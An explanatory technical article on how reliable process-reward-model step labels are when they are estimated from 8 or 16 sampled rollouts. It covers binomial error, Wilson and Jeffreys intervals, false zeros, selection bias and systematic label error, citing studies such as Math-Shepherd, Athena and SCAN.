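# Statistical reliability of automatically generated step labels from small numbers of rollouts

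## How step labels are made by sampling completions

A process reward model (PRM) is a language model that scores each step of a written solution, usually to a mathematics problem. To train one, developers need many solutions with a label on every step. Human experts can supply the labels, but a cheaper method has become common since 2023. A language model completes the solution several times from a given step, a program checks the final answers, and the share of correct answers becomes the step's label. Each label is an estimate from only a few attempts, usually 8 or 16, so it can have a large margin of error. A reward model may learn from millions of these labels.

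### What a process reward model is for

Language models solve hard problems by writing out their reasoning step by step, and one bad step can make the final answer wrong. A process reward model (PRM) is trained on feedback for every step. An outcome reward model, the simpler alternative, is trained only on whether each solution reached the right answer. Its training data don't show where a failed solution went wrong, and faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer gets full credit. Developers use PRMs to pick the best of many candidate solutions, to guide a search through partial solutions, or to supply the reward when training another model by reinforcement learning.

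In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI had people label each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, and trained a PRM on the labels. The PRM then chose among many candidate solutions to each of 500 test problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. It chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, a higher share than an outcome reward model or a majority vote achieved.

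The labels behind that result, which the team released as PRM800K, took a lot of work to collect. The full dataset has 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions, of which about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions were suitable for training. To qualify, labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 screening questions. The team then kept checking their work and removed those whose quality slipped. Collecting human labels was too expensive to repeat, so Lightman and colleagues used their largest reward model in place of human labellers to test their own design choices.

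*VisualPRM* (Weiyun Wang, Zhangwei Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports the cost of similar work, the human labelling of a test set of problems with images. Thirteen people with university degrees labelled 26,950 steps in three days, at about $37 per person per day. That is roughly five cents a step, and 690 steps per person per day. At the same pace, labelling the two million steps in the team's training set would have taken about 2,900 person-days and $107,000. A large laboratory could afford that once, though annotators who can follow competition mathematics may well cost more. Human labels also go out of date, because they belong to the solutions of one particular model. *Math-Shepherd* (Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues, 2023) found that PRM800K served the team's open models less well than their own automatic labels did, and attributed this partly to PRM800K's solutions having come from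 GPT-4. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes human labels as resource-intensive and limited in scale, but still treats them as the benchmark for other methods.

### The procedure on one problem

Peiyi Wang and colleagues replaced the human labeller with sampling. Their procedure is easiest to follow with an example, which Lightman and colleagues used to illustrate their labelling screen. The task is to find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. The answer is 14.

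A language model writes a solution, here in three steps:

1. Call the numerator x, so the denominator is 3x − 7.
2. Then x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, so 5x = 6x − 14.
3. So x = 14.

Step boundaries are a matter of convention. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team cut solutions at blank lines. Weiyun Wang and colleagues allowed at most 12 steps and merged the surplus. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) at Google ignored line breaks and aimed for about 16 pieces of similar length.

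A *prefix* is the problem plus the steps written so far. To label step 1, a developer gives the prefix that ends in step 1 to a language model, the *completer*, and has it finish the solution n times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ. Each attempt, run to a final answer, is a *rollout*. A program compares each final answer with the correct answer, 14, but does not check the reasoning, so a rollout that reaches 14 through faulty reasoning counts as a success. Because the labels depend on this comparison, the method works only for problems with a known answer that a program can check.

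Suppose that 6 of 8 rollouts end in 14. The *success count* is K = 6 out of n = 8, and developers turn it into a label in one of two ways:

- The *soft label* is the success rate K/n, here 0.75.
- The *hard label* is "correct" if K is at least 1 and "incorrect" if K is 0. Here it is "correct".

The hard label looks lenient, since one success in eight rollouts is enough. Luo and colleagues argue that a prefix should count as correct if a right answer can still follow from it, false positives aside. Peiyi Wang and colleagues trained on hard labels because a language model can learn them as two special tokens, with no change to its architecture. Soft labels need a loss function that accepts fractions, commonly the cross-entropy −(K/n) log s − (1 − K/n) log(1 − s), where s is the PRM's score for the step. This loss is smallest at s = K/n, so training pulls the score toward whatever fraction of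 the eight rollouts happened to succeed.

Some developers compare a step's success rate with that of the step before it. Weiyun Wang and colleagues also tried three-way labels, which record whether the success rate rose, stayed level or fell. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) applies the method to software testing and labels a step positive if its success rate is high enough relative to that of the preceding prefix. For a first step, or a step after a prefix with no successes, the cut-off is 0.5.

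### The quantity behind the label

If the developer ran another 8 rollouts from the same prefix, K might come out as 7 or 5. K varies between runs, but the *step value* p is fixed. It is the true probability that the completer reaches the right answer from the prefix ending in that step. Nobody observes p directly. It also depends on the completer, and a stronger model would usually have a higher p from the same prefix.

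The tree below shows step values for the fraction problem, with a slip added at each of the first two steps. All the numbers are illustrative.

```
The bare problem                              p = 0.73   K = 5 of 8
|
|-- Step 1: denominator is 3x - 7             p = 0.80   K = 6 of 8
|   |
|   |-- Step 2: so 5x = 6x - 14               p = 0.95   K = 8 of 8
|   |
|   |-- Step 2 with a slip: so 5x = 6x - 7    p = 0.20   K = 2 of 8
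|
|-- Step 1 with a slip: denominator is 7 - 3x p = 0.10   K = 0 of 8
```

The value at the top, 0.73, is the *problem-level value*, the completer's chance of success when it starts from the bare problem. The *parent value* of a step is the step value of the prefix one step earlier, so both versions of step 2 have a parent value of 0.80. Both versions of step 1 follow directly from the problem, so their parent value is 0.73.

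In the tree, a parent's value is the average of the values one step later, weighted by how often the completer writes each next step. If the completer gets step 2 right (value 0.95) 80% of the time and makes the slip (value 0.20) the other 20%, the parent's value is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.80. The same calculation at the top of the tree, with a 90% chance of a correct first step, gives 0.73. This rule covers steps that the completer itself would write. When a different model wrote the solution, as in *Math-Shepherd*, it may contain a step that the completer would hardly ever write, and that step's value can be far from its parent's.

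The *bias* of an estimate is the difference between its average over many repetitions and the true value. K/n is an unbiased estimate of p because high and low counts balance out over many batches of rollouts. *Variance* is the average squared distance between an estimate and its own average. For K/n, it measures how much the estimate varies from batch to batch, and it falls as n grows. *Mean squared error* (MSE) is the average squared distance between an estimate and the true value, and it equals the variance plus the square of the bias. A slightly biased estimate can therefore have a lower MSE than an unbiased one if its variance is small enough.

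### How many rollouts developers use, and what they cost

Most of the well-known datasets use 8 rollouts per prefix. Peiyi Wang and colleagues chose that number for MATH and GSM8K, and others followed, including Chen, He and colleagues (2025) in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*. VisualPRM400K, the training set of Weiyun Wang and colleagues, uses 16.

| Source | Amount of labelled data | Rollouts per prefix (n) | Labels used in training |
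|---|---|---|---|
| Peiyi Wang and colleagues (Math-Shepherd) | about 170,000 GSM8K and 270,000 MATH solutions | 8 | hard |
| Luo and colleagues (OmegaPRM) | 1.5 million steps, from 12,000 problems | 8 | soft in the main results |
| Zhang and colleagues (Qwen) | sets of 860,000 and 3 million solutions | 8 | both; hard in the released models |
| Chen and colleagues (BiRM) | 225,000 solutions | 8 | both |
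| Weiyun Wang and colleagues (VisualPRM400K) | about 400,000 solutions, 2 million steps | 16 | hard |

VisualPRM400K is also useful for statistical work because its version 1.1 records K for every prefix. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for that reason. A hard label alone does not show whether one rollout succeeded or all sixteen did.

The numbers stay this low because of cost. The number of rollouts is

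solutions × steps per solution × rollouts per step.

VisualPRM400K has 2 million steps with 16 rollouts each, which makes 32 million rollouts. Qwen's smaller set is missing figures for steps per solution and solution length, but *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) reports 8.845 steps and about 625 tokens (word fragments) per solution on comparable data. With those figures, 860,000 solutions × 8.845 steps × 8 rollouts is about 61 million rollouts. Rollouts get shorter the later they start, so the average one is about half a solution, or 313 tokens. The total is then about 19 billion tokens, about 35 times as many as in the original solutions. With 64 rollouts per step, it would be 152 billion.

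*Athena* (2025) reports that labelling 300,000 samples by rollouts took 20 days on eight AMD MI-250 processors, while training the PRM on them took 12 hours. Labelling takes even longer when solutions are long. A solution with twice as many steps has twice as many prefixes to label, and each rollout is about twice as long, so labelling it takes about four times as much computation. Royer, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Monte Carlo Net Information Gain*, therefore describe the computation required by the Math-Shepherd procedure as quadratic in the number of steps.

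Luo and colleagues reduced the computation needed per label by using a binary search to find the first wrong step, instead of sampling from every step, and by reusing old rollouts. With the same amount of computation, they obtained 15 million labelled steps, against 200,000 by the plain procedure. They used this efficiency to produce more labels, and still based each estimate on 8 rollouts. Zhang and colleagues concede that 8 rollouts give a crude estimate with high variance, but suspect that the benefit of sampling more would not justify the extra computation.

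### What a label is supposed to measure

Step 2 of the solution contains an algebra error that gives 5x = 6x − 7. In 2 of 8 rollouts, the completer corrected the error or went back to the original equation, and reached 14. The step therefore gets a soft label of 0.25 and a hard label of "correct". Whether these labels are good depends on what the developer wants to know.

A step label can measure either p, the chance of success from that step, or whether the step is correct, which does not depend on which model finishes the solution. Zhang and colleagues reserve the name PRM for a model that judges correctness, and call one that predicts success a value model. Peiyi Wang and colleagues define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer, and accept that this definition introduces some noise. Li and colleagues directly target the probability of success. Chen and colleagues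 use both measures. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, marks each step as right or wrong, rollouts estimate the chance of success, and their reward model has a separate output for each.

Which errors matter depends on whether the developer wants the label to measure the chance of success or the step's correctness. K/n directly estimates the chance of success, p, so the only error in that case is *sampling error*, the difference between K/n and p, which shrinks as n grows. A developer who wants to measure correctness also faces *systematic label error*, the difference between p and the step's actual correctness, which more rollouts don't reduce. For example, with a million rollouts, the label for 5x = 6x − 7 would be very close to 0.20 even though the step is wrong.

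## How large the sampling error of one label is

The soft label for the faulty step 5x = 6x − 7 was 0.25, which was close to the step value of 0.20 partly by luck. Another eight rollouts from the same prefix would give a label of 0 about 17% of the time and 0.375 about 15% of the time. A reward model that learns to match K/n exactly may therefore be learning noise, as Li and colleagues warn in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*.

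### The binomial model of the success count

The size of the error follows from two conditions. Every rollout from a prefix must have the same chance p of success, and the outcome of one rollout must not affect another. Both hold when a developer samples each rollout separately, with the same completer and the same settings. The success count then follows the binomial distribution, the same one that describes the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin:

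P(K = k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n rollouts succeed. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) state this result as a theorem about step labels in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction* and build the rest of their analysis on it.

For the correct first step of the fraction problem, with p = 0.80 and n = 8, the formula gives these probabilities:

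| Success count K | Soft label | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.000 | 16.8% |
| 7 | 0.875 | 33.6% |
| 6 | 0.750 | 29.4% |
| 5 | 0.625 | 14.7% |
| 4 | 0.500 | 4.6% |
| 3 or fewer | 0.375 or less | 1.0% |

Eight rollouts can only produce labels that are multiples of 0.125, so no label can equal a true success rate of 0.80. At that rate, about one label in five is 0.625 or lower, and about one in six is 1.

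The *standard error* summarises this spread in one number. It is the square root of the variance of K/n, and the derivation is short:

1. Score a rollout 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Its average score is p.
2. A success lies 1 − p from that average and a failure lies p from it. The variance of one score is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p).
3. Variances of independent scores add up, so K has variance np(1 − p).
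4. Dividing K by n divides its variance by n². The variance of K/n is p(1 − p)/n, and the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n).

| Step value p | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 32 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.125 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

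The error shrinks with the square root of the number of rollouts, so halving it takes four times as many. Going from 8 rollouts to 32 still leaves an error of 0.09 for a step with a 50% chance of success.

Sampling error is largest for steps with success rates near the middle of the range, but most steps in real training data lie outside it. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 0.857 for version 1.1 of VisualPRM400K, which has 3.17 million labelled steps with 16 rollouts each. Because p(1 − p) is concave, its average over all steps cannot exceed its value at the average p. The average sampling variance is therefore at most 0.857 × 0.143/16, or 0.0077, so the typical error is at most 0.088. With 8 rollouts, it would be at most 0.124. The real figures must be lower because step values vary a good deal.

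### Intervals for small counts

A developer who has only K and n, and not p, can calculate a *confidence interval*. A 95% interval is a range from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Most textbooks give the Wald interval, which substitutes K/n for p in the standard error:

K/n ± 1.96 × √((K/n)(1 − K/n)/n)

This interval fails when every rollout has the same outcome. If K = 0, both K/n and the estimated standard error are 0, so the interval runs from 0 to 0. Eight failures in eight rollouts would then imply that the completer can never succeed from that prefix. If K = n, the interval shrinks to the single point 1. A similar problem occurs in reinforcement learning, where common methods estimate a model's average reward from a small group of attempts at each problem. *Discounted Beta-Bernoulli Reward Estimation for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable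 Rewards* (2026) notes that the estimated variance can fall to zero when all the attempts get the same reward.

Two other intervals avoid the problem. The *Wilson interval* keeps every value of p for which the observed K/n lies within 1.96 standard errors, and it calculates the standard error from that p instead of from K/n. After 0 of 8, for instance, p = 0.1 stays in, since its standard error is 0.11 and the observed 0 is less than one standard error away. A p of 0.4 drops out, because 0 is 2.3 standard errors away. With z = 1.96, the limits are

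(K + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± (z√n/(n + z²)) × √((K/n)(1 − K/n) + z²/(4n))

The *Jeffreys interval* is a Bayesian interval. Adding the observed counts to a prior worth half a success and half a failure gives a Beta distribution with parameters K + ½ and n − K + ½, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. The lower limit is 0 when K is 0, and the upper limit is 1 when K is n.

| Count | Soft label | Textbook (Wald) | Wilson | Jeffreys |
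|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0.32 | 0 to 0.26 |
| 3 of 16 | 0.19 | −0.004 to 0.38 | 0.07 to 0.43 | 0.06 to 0.42 |
| 30 of 32 | 0.94 | 0.85 to 1.02 | 0.80 to 0.98 | 0.81 to 0.99 |

The textbook interval fails in all three rows, and in the second and third it includes impossible values. The other two intervals broadly agree. A label of 0 from eight rollouts is compatible with a step value of about 0.3, and a label of 3/16 could belong to a step that almost never succeeds or to one that succeeds two times in five.

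For a step with p = 0.9 and n = 8, all eight rollouts succeed 43% of the time. When they do, the nominal 95% textbook interval shrinks to the point 1 and misses 0.9. Overall, it contains the true value in only 56% of samples, while the Wilson interval contains it in 96%.

A somewhat larger n does not reliably fix the textbook formula either. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the exact coverage of its interval and found that it rises and falls as n increases. At p = 0.5, the interval contains the true value 95.1% of the time with 17 observations, 90.4% with 18 and 91.9% with 40. They recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for 40 observations or fewer, a range that includes nearly every step-labelling budget in use.

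More recent work on evaluating language models reaches the same conclusion. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions and found that the textbook interval covered the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior did well at every size. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also favours Wilson for a single success rate, and warns against bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed data, for samples under 100. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for samples smaller than 15, so it would report none for a label from 8 rollouts.

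### Hard labels and false zeros

The standard error describes soft labels, and hard labels behave differently. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) defines a soft label as the average of the n outcomes and a hard label as their maximum. With more rollouts, the average settles near p, while the maximum can never decrease.

A hard label is "incorrect" only if all n rollouts fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)^n. If the step is sound, that label is wrong.

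| Step value p | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 32 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 85% | 72% | 52% | 27% |
| 0.05 | 66% | 44% | 19% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 43% | 19% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 17% | 3% | 0.1% | under 0.01% |
| 0.3 | 6% | 0.3% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

With eight rollouts, a step with an even chance of success gets the same hard label almost every time, while its soft label has a standard error of 0.18. When the chance of success is 0.083, the hard label is equally likely to be 0 or 1. False zeros therefore arise mainly on hard problems and with weak completers.

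The risk of mislabeling a step also adds up over a solution. Suppose a correct solution has nine steps, and the completer has a 30% chance of success from each. With 8 rollouts per step, the chance that at least one of these correct steps is labeled "incorrect" is 41%. With 16 rollouts it is 3%, so doubling the number of rollouts reduces this error far more than the square-root rule suggests.

*Nice Fold or Hero Call* (2026), a study of when a language model should give up on a problem, measured how often zeros turn out to be false by adding rollouts on whole problems from four benchmarks. Of the problems with no success in the first 8 rollouts, 19.31% had one by the 16th. Of those still at zero after 16, only 0.43% had a success by the 24th, and none of the rest had one by the 32nd. A problem with a 10% success rate would have a 57% chance of at least one success in eight further rollouts,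 so at most about 0.8% of the problems still at zero after 16 can have had a success rate that high. On those benchmarks, 16 rollouts removed most of the false zeros that 8 had left. Prefixes may include more cases with a small but real chance of success than whole problems do. A zero is also much stronger evidence of a mistake when the parent value is high than when the completer rarely solves the problem.

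More rollouts can also make a hard label more likely to mark a faulty step as correct. For the faulty step 5x = 6x − 7, which has a step value of 0.20, the probability of a "correct" hard label is 83% for n = 8, 97% for n = 16 and 99.9% for n = 32. *Athena* lists the number of samples, the difficulty of the problem and the ability of the completer among the factors that decide a hard label. A developer who pools hard labels from 8 rollouts with hard labels from 32 is therefore mixing a stricter test with a more lenient one.

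### Why differences between steps are noisier

Some labelling schemes look at how much a step changes the success rate, which means subtracting one noisy label from another. Rollouts from the two prefixes are independent, so the variances add, and the standard error of the difference is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

If both values are near 0.5, the standard error of the difference between two labels is √(0.5/n), about 1.4 times the error of a single label. It is 0.25 for 8 rollouts per step, 0.18 for 16, 0.125 for 32 and 0.09 for 64. The changes a developer wants to measure are often smaller than the values themselves, so the relative error grows by much more than 1.4 times.

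If a step leaves the success rate unchanged at 0.5, labels estimated from 8 rollouts before it and 8 after it differ by 0.25 or more in 45% of cases. With 16 rollouts on each side, the two labels are exactly equal only 14% of the time. The three-way labels that Weiyun Wang and colleagues tried would therefore be wrong for most such steps if "stayed level" required an exact tie.

Sampling error can also hide a real improvement. In the fraction problem, the correct second step raises the completer's chance of reaching the right answer from 0.80 to 0.95. With 8 rollouts per step, the second step's label is lower than the first's in 8% of cases and equal to it in another 22%, so the labels show no gain about 30% of the time.

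A common rule of thumb treats a difference as real when it is at least two standard errors. To make a difference of 0.1 that large near p = 0.5, a developer needs √(0.5/n) = 0.05, which gives n = 200 rollouts per step. Even that is optimistic. When the true difference is exactly two standard errors, the observed one falls short of the threshold half the time, and catching four out of five such differences takes about 390 rollouts per step. The requirement eases for bigger changes and away from the middle:

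| True difference | Rollouts per step, values near 0.5 | Rollouts per step, values near 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 800 | 288 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 72 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 18 |

Successive differences also share a label. If step 3's label is too low by chance, the solution seems to get worse at step 3 and then recover at step 4, even though neither happened. When the standard errors are equal, the noise in two successive differences has a correlation of −0.5, so sampling noise easily produces an apparent slip followed immediately by an apparent recovery.

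### Why the lowest and highest labels are partly luck

Everything so far applies to a step chosen in advance. Developers often choose a step because of its label, such as the step with the lowest label in a solution, to find where the reasoning broke down. Choosing a step this way introduces additional error.

Suppose a solution has nine steps, each with a step value of 0.80, and each step gets 8 rollouts. Each label is correct on average, but the lowest of the nine averages 0.58 and the highest averages 0.98. A chart of these labels would seem to show a weak step and a strong one, even though all the steps are equally good. With 16 rollouts per step, the lowest label still averages 0.64.

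Statisticians call this the *winner's curse* because it usually comes up when someone picks the best result. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) analyses it for companies that test several versions of a product and adopt the one with the best result. The winner's result is high partly because that version is good and partly because it was lucky. The maximum is a convex function, so by Jensen's inequality the largest estimate is, on average, at least as large as the largest true value. Similarly, the smallest estimate is, on average, no larger than the smallest true value.

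Berman and colleagues distinguish two errors that have counterparts in step labels. The first is the gap between the lowest label and the true value of the step that received it. The second is the gap between the lowest label and the lowest true value in the solution, which may belong to a different step. Both gaps average 0.22 in the example with nine equal steps. When the true values differ slightly, the two gaps differ too, because the developer will sometimes pick a step that doesn't have the lowest true value.

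The problem is smaller when one step is much worse than the others. If eight steps have a value of 0.80 and one has 0.10, the bad step gets the lowest label more than 99% of the time, and that label averages about 0.10. This agrees with the simulations by Berman and colleagues, in which the uncorrected estimate had the least bias when the true differences were large. Selection does the most harm when every step looks middling and the developer still singles out the lowest one.

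Averaging labels over a whole solution also reduces the effect of chance. In one experiment on VisualPRM400K, *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* ranked solutions by their average label and kept the lowest quarter. A typical solution there has five or six steps, so its average label draws on about 90 rollouts. The selected solutions are still a little better than their labels suggest, but the gap is much smaller than it would be for a single step chosen because it had the lowest of several labels.

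### Why no unbiased estimate does better

Given only the n outcomes, K/n has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimator of p. Sun and colleagues restate this classical result for step labels.

The proof compares the variance of K/n with a known lower limit. *Fisher information* measures how sharply the probability of the observed outcomes changes as p changes. One rollout provides information of 1/(p(1 − p)), and n independent rollouts provide n times as much. By the *Cramér–Rao bound*, the variance of an unbiased estimator of p cannot be lower than 1 divided by the total information. This limit is p(1 − p)/n, which equals the variance of K/n.

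Under the theorem, a developer can still reduce the error by accepting some bias or by using information from outside the n rollouts. The simplest biased estimate adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives (K + 1)/(n + 2) and pulls every label toward 0.5. With n = 8, this reduces the mean squared error from 0.031 to 0.020 when p = 0.5, but doubles it from 0.006 to 0.012 when p = 0.95. The biased and unbiased estimates have equal error at p of about 0.14 and 0.86, so a developer whose steps mostly have values above 0.86 would make the typical label worse.

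The value 0.5 has nothing to do with the step being labeled, and other rollouts on the same problem can supply a more relevant one. Sun and colleagues combine a step's own success rate with that of the next step, which in theory keeps the estimate unbiased. The parent value and the problem-level value could also be used, and a developer who labels every step of a solution has already run most of the rollouts needed to estimate them.

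## Errors that more rollouts do not remove

Rollouts from the parent step or the bare problem can help a developer estimate p, the step's chance of success, more accurately. But even a perfect estimate of p leaves systematic errors in labels meant to show whether the step is correct, because a wrong step can have a high chance of success and a correct step can have a low one.

### Splitting the error in two

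Let c be 1 if a step is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The error of a soft label is then the sum of two gaps:

K/n − c = (K/n − p) + (p − c)

The first gap is the sampling error and the second is the systematic label error. Because K/n equals p on average, the two gaps don't interact when squared, and the mean squared error is

p(1 − p)/n + (p − c)²

Only the first term contains n. The faulty step 5x = 6x − 7 has p = 0.20 and c = 0, so with 8 rollouts its mean squared error is 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.06. With 64 rollouts, which take eight times the computation, the error is 0.0025 + 0.04 = 0.0425, a reduction of less than a third.

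For a correct step, the second term, which is the systematic part, is (1 − p)². It is larger than the first term whenever p is below n/(n + 1). With 8 rollouts, the systematic part is therefore larger for any correct step with a value below 0.89 and any wrong step with a value above 0.11.

With hard labels, however, more rollouts remove false zeros but also cause more wrong steps to be labeled "correct". With unlimited rollouts, every step with p above zero would be labeled "correct", and nearly all the remaining errors would be wrong steps with that label.

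The main remedies act on different parts of the error:

| Remedy | Sampling error | Systematic error |
|---|---|---|
| More rollouts from the same completer | falls | stays (soft labels) |
| Shrinkage toward a parent or problem-level value | can fall | stays |
| A different completer | changes with p | can rise or fall |
| Keeping only steps on which two completers agree | falls | falls where their mistakes differ |
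| Not counting rollouts that repair the step | changes little | falls for wrong steps |
| A person or a second model judging the step | does not arise | depends on the judge |

A developer who has human labels for some steps can measure the average size of each part separately, even with few rollouts. For each step, (K/n)(1 − K/n)/(n − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the sampling variance. The developer averages (K/n − c)² over many steps and subtracts the average of these estimates. The difference estimates the average of (p − c)². For the correct first step of the fraction problem, with K = 6 of 8, the calculation gives 0.0625 − 0.0268 = 0.036, close to the true 0.04, though an estimate from a single step would often be much further off. The main studies of label noise instead report how often hard labels, usually from 8 rollouts, agree with human labels, a coarser measure that combines the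 two errors.

### Why a step's value can differ from its correctness

A strong completer can repair a wrong step, and its rollout then counts as a success for that step. *Athena* gives an example in which the problem asks for the smallest possible sum of two perfect squares, x² and y², that differ by 133. The solution so far wrongly factorises 133 as 13 × 10 and concludes that x + y = 13 and x − y = 10. A strong completer computed x = 11.5, which is not a whole number, so it factorised 133 again as 19 × 7 and reached the correct answer, 205. A weaker completer carried on with the fractions and got the wrong answer, so its rollout correctly counted against the step.

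In their study of multimodal training data, Li and colleagues argue that when only a few of 16 rollouts from a step succeed, it is often because the completer repaired an error in the step. A hard label of "correct" on such a step acts like a flipped label. However, correct steps also have few successes when the completer rarely solves the problem.

A weak completer causes the opposite error. Suppose that a small model that is poor at algebra continues the fraction problem from the correct first step and reaches 14 only 5% of the time. As the developer adds rollouts, the step's soft label will settle near 0.05. With 8 rollouts, the hard label will be "incorrect" 66% of the time. In this case, more rollouts would eventually fix the hard label but not the soft one.

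The third cause is a wrong argument that happens to give the right answer. Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. A rollout that reaches the right answer this way counts as a success even though it never corrects the mistake. Guessing has the same effect, so *Athena* turned multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones.

Zhang and colleagues sampled solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a mathematics model, and checked the reasoning by hand in some that had the right answer. The share of these with a faulty step was 5.1% on GSM8K (school-level word problems), 11.9% on MATH, 27.4% on OlympiadBench and 43.4% on Omni-MATH. The last two contain olympiad-level problems, and on problems this hard a right answer is weak evidence that the steps leading to it are correct.

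Some labelling methods assume that a solution with the right answer contains no mistakes. Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation*, label every step of such a solution as correct without running rollouts, so any errors in these labels are entirely systematic. If the 11.9% rate for MATH applied to their data, which also comes from MATH, about one in eight of these solutions would contain a wrong step labelled "correct". The true share could be higher, because they choose the right-answer solutions about which the model was least certain.

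### How the completer and the problem affect the labels

The value of p for a step depends on the completer, but the step's correctness does not, so if two completers have different values of p for the same step, at least one of them has systematic error. *Athena* used this fact to filter labels. It labelled the steps of solutions to 50 problems from PRM800K, using 8 rollouts each from a weak completer, Mistral-7B-Instruct, and a strong one, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The hard labels matched the human labels 78.2% of the time for the weak completer and 83.4% for the strong one. Where the two completers agreed, their labels matched the human labels 94.1% of the time.

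These three percentages also determine how much data the filter discards. When two yes-or-no labels disagree, exactly one is right, so the two completers' accuracies add up to 1 + a(2 × 0.941 − 1), where a is the share of steps on which they agree. Solving for a gives about 70%, so the filter discards about 30% of steps. Both completers were wrong on about 4% of all steps, close to the 3.6% expected if their errors were independent. Combining a weak and a strong completer therefore seems to work because they make different mistakes. But requiring agreement also removes labels that are wrong because of unlucky sampling, and with only 8 rollouts per completer, the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from that.

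*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studied how label noise varies with a problem's difficulty for a given completer. It used ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step, if there is one. Four completers, two Llama and two Qwen models, each ran 8 rollouts per step, and the first step with no successful rollouts was the predicted error. Each completer also attempted every problem 16 times from the start to estimate the problem-level value, which *SCAN* calls the completer's self-confidence.

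A prediction can be too early, when a correct step gets a false zero, or too late, when a wrong step gets at least one success. Early predictions were concentrated on problems that the completer seldom solved. Late predictions from the stronger Qwen model were concentrated on problems that it usually solved, which is consistent with it repairing mistakes. Late predictions from the Llama model were spread more evenly. Even on problems with high self-confidence, predictions often missed the exact step. Most of these misses were late, and small misses were more common than large ones. Of the labelled samples, 56.2% from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 51.8% from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct were noisy.

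Ding and colleagues attribute both kinds of error to the completer's limited ability, but sampling error probably explains many of the early predictions. If a solution has five correct steps and the completer has a 10% chance of success from each, then with 8 rollouts per step there is a 94% chance that at least one step gets no successes. With 64 rollouts, the chance is below 1%. More rollouts would therefore remove many of the early errors, but they would also create more late ones. Because the study used only n = 8, its results cannot show how much of the 56.2% comes from sampling error and how much from the completer's limited ability.

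### SCAN's correction

SCAN's correction uses the problem-level value in two ways. First, it decides which solutions to use:

1. The completer writes 64 or 128 solutions to each problem, and the share that reach the right answer becomes its self-confidence.
2. Right-answer solutions to high-confidence problems become positive examples without further checks.
3. Wrong-answer solutions to high-confidence problems get 8 rollouts per step, starting from the first step and stopping at the first step with no successes.

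Second, the problem-level value adjusts the labels just before that stopping point, where late predictions are most likely to have let a wrong step through. Steps up to two places before the first zero get a soft label of

min((K/n) / self-confidence, 1)

Earlier steps keep their hard labels. Suppose that 5x = 6x − 7 had 2 successes in 8 and the next step had none. The hard label for 5x = 6x − 7 would wrongly be 1. With a problem-level value of 0.73, SCAN's label is 0.25/0.73 = 0.34, which is better than 1 but worse than the plain soft label of 0.25. Dividing by the problem-level value can only raise a soft label. This helps when a completer of middling ability continues from a correct step. For example, 4 successes in 8 on a problem with a value of 0.5 become a label of 1. But division also magnifies sampling error, and on that problem it doubles the standard error, ignoring the cap at 1.

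After the correction, the share of noisy samples fell from 56.2% to 19.1% for Llama and from 51.8% to 29.4% for Qwen. At least part of this drop comes from leaving out problems with low self-confidence. That would also explain why Qwen, the stronger completer, ended up with noisier data, since its late predictions are concentrated on the high-confidence problems that SCAN keeps.

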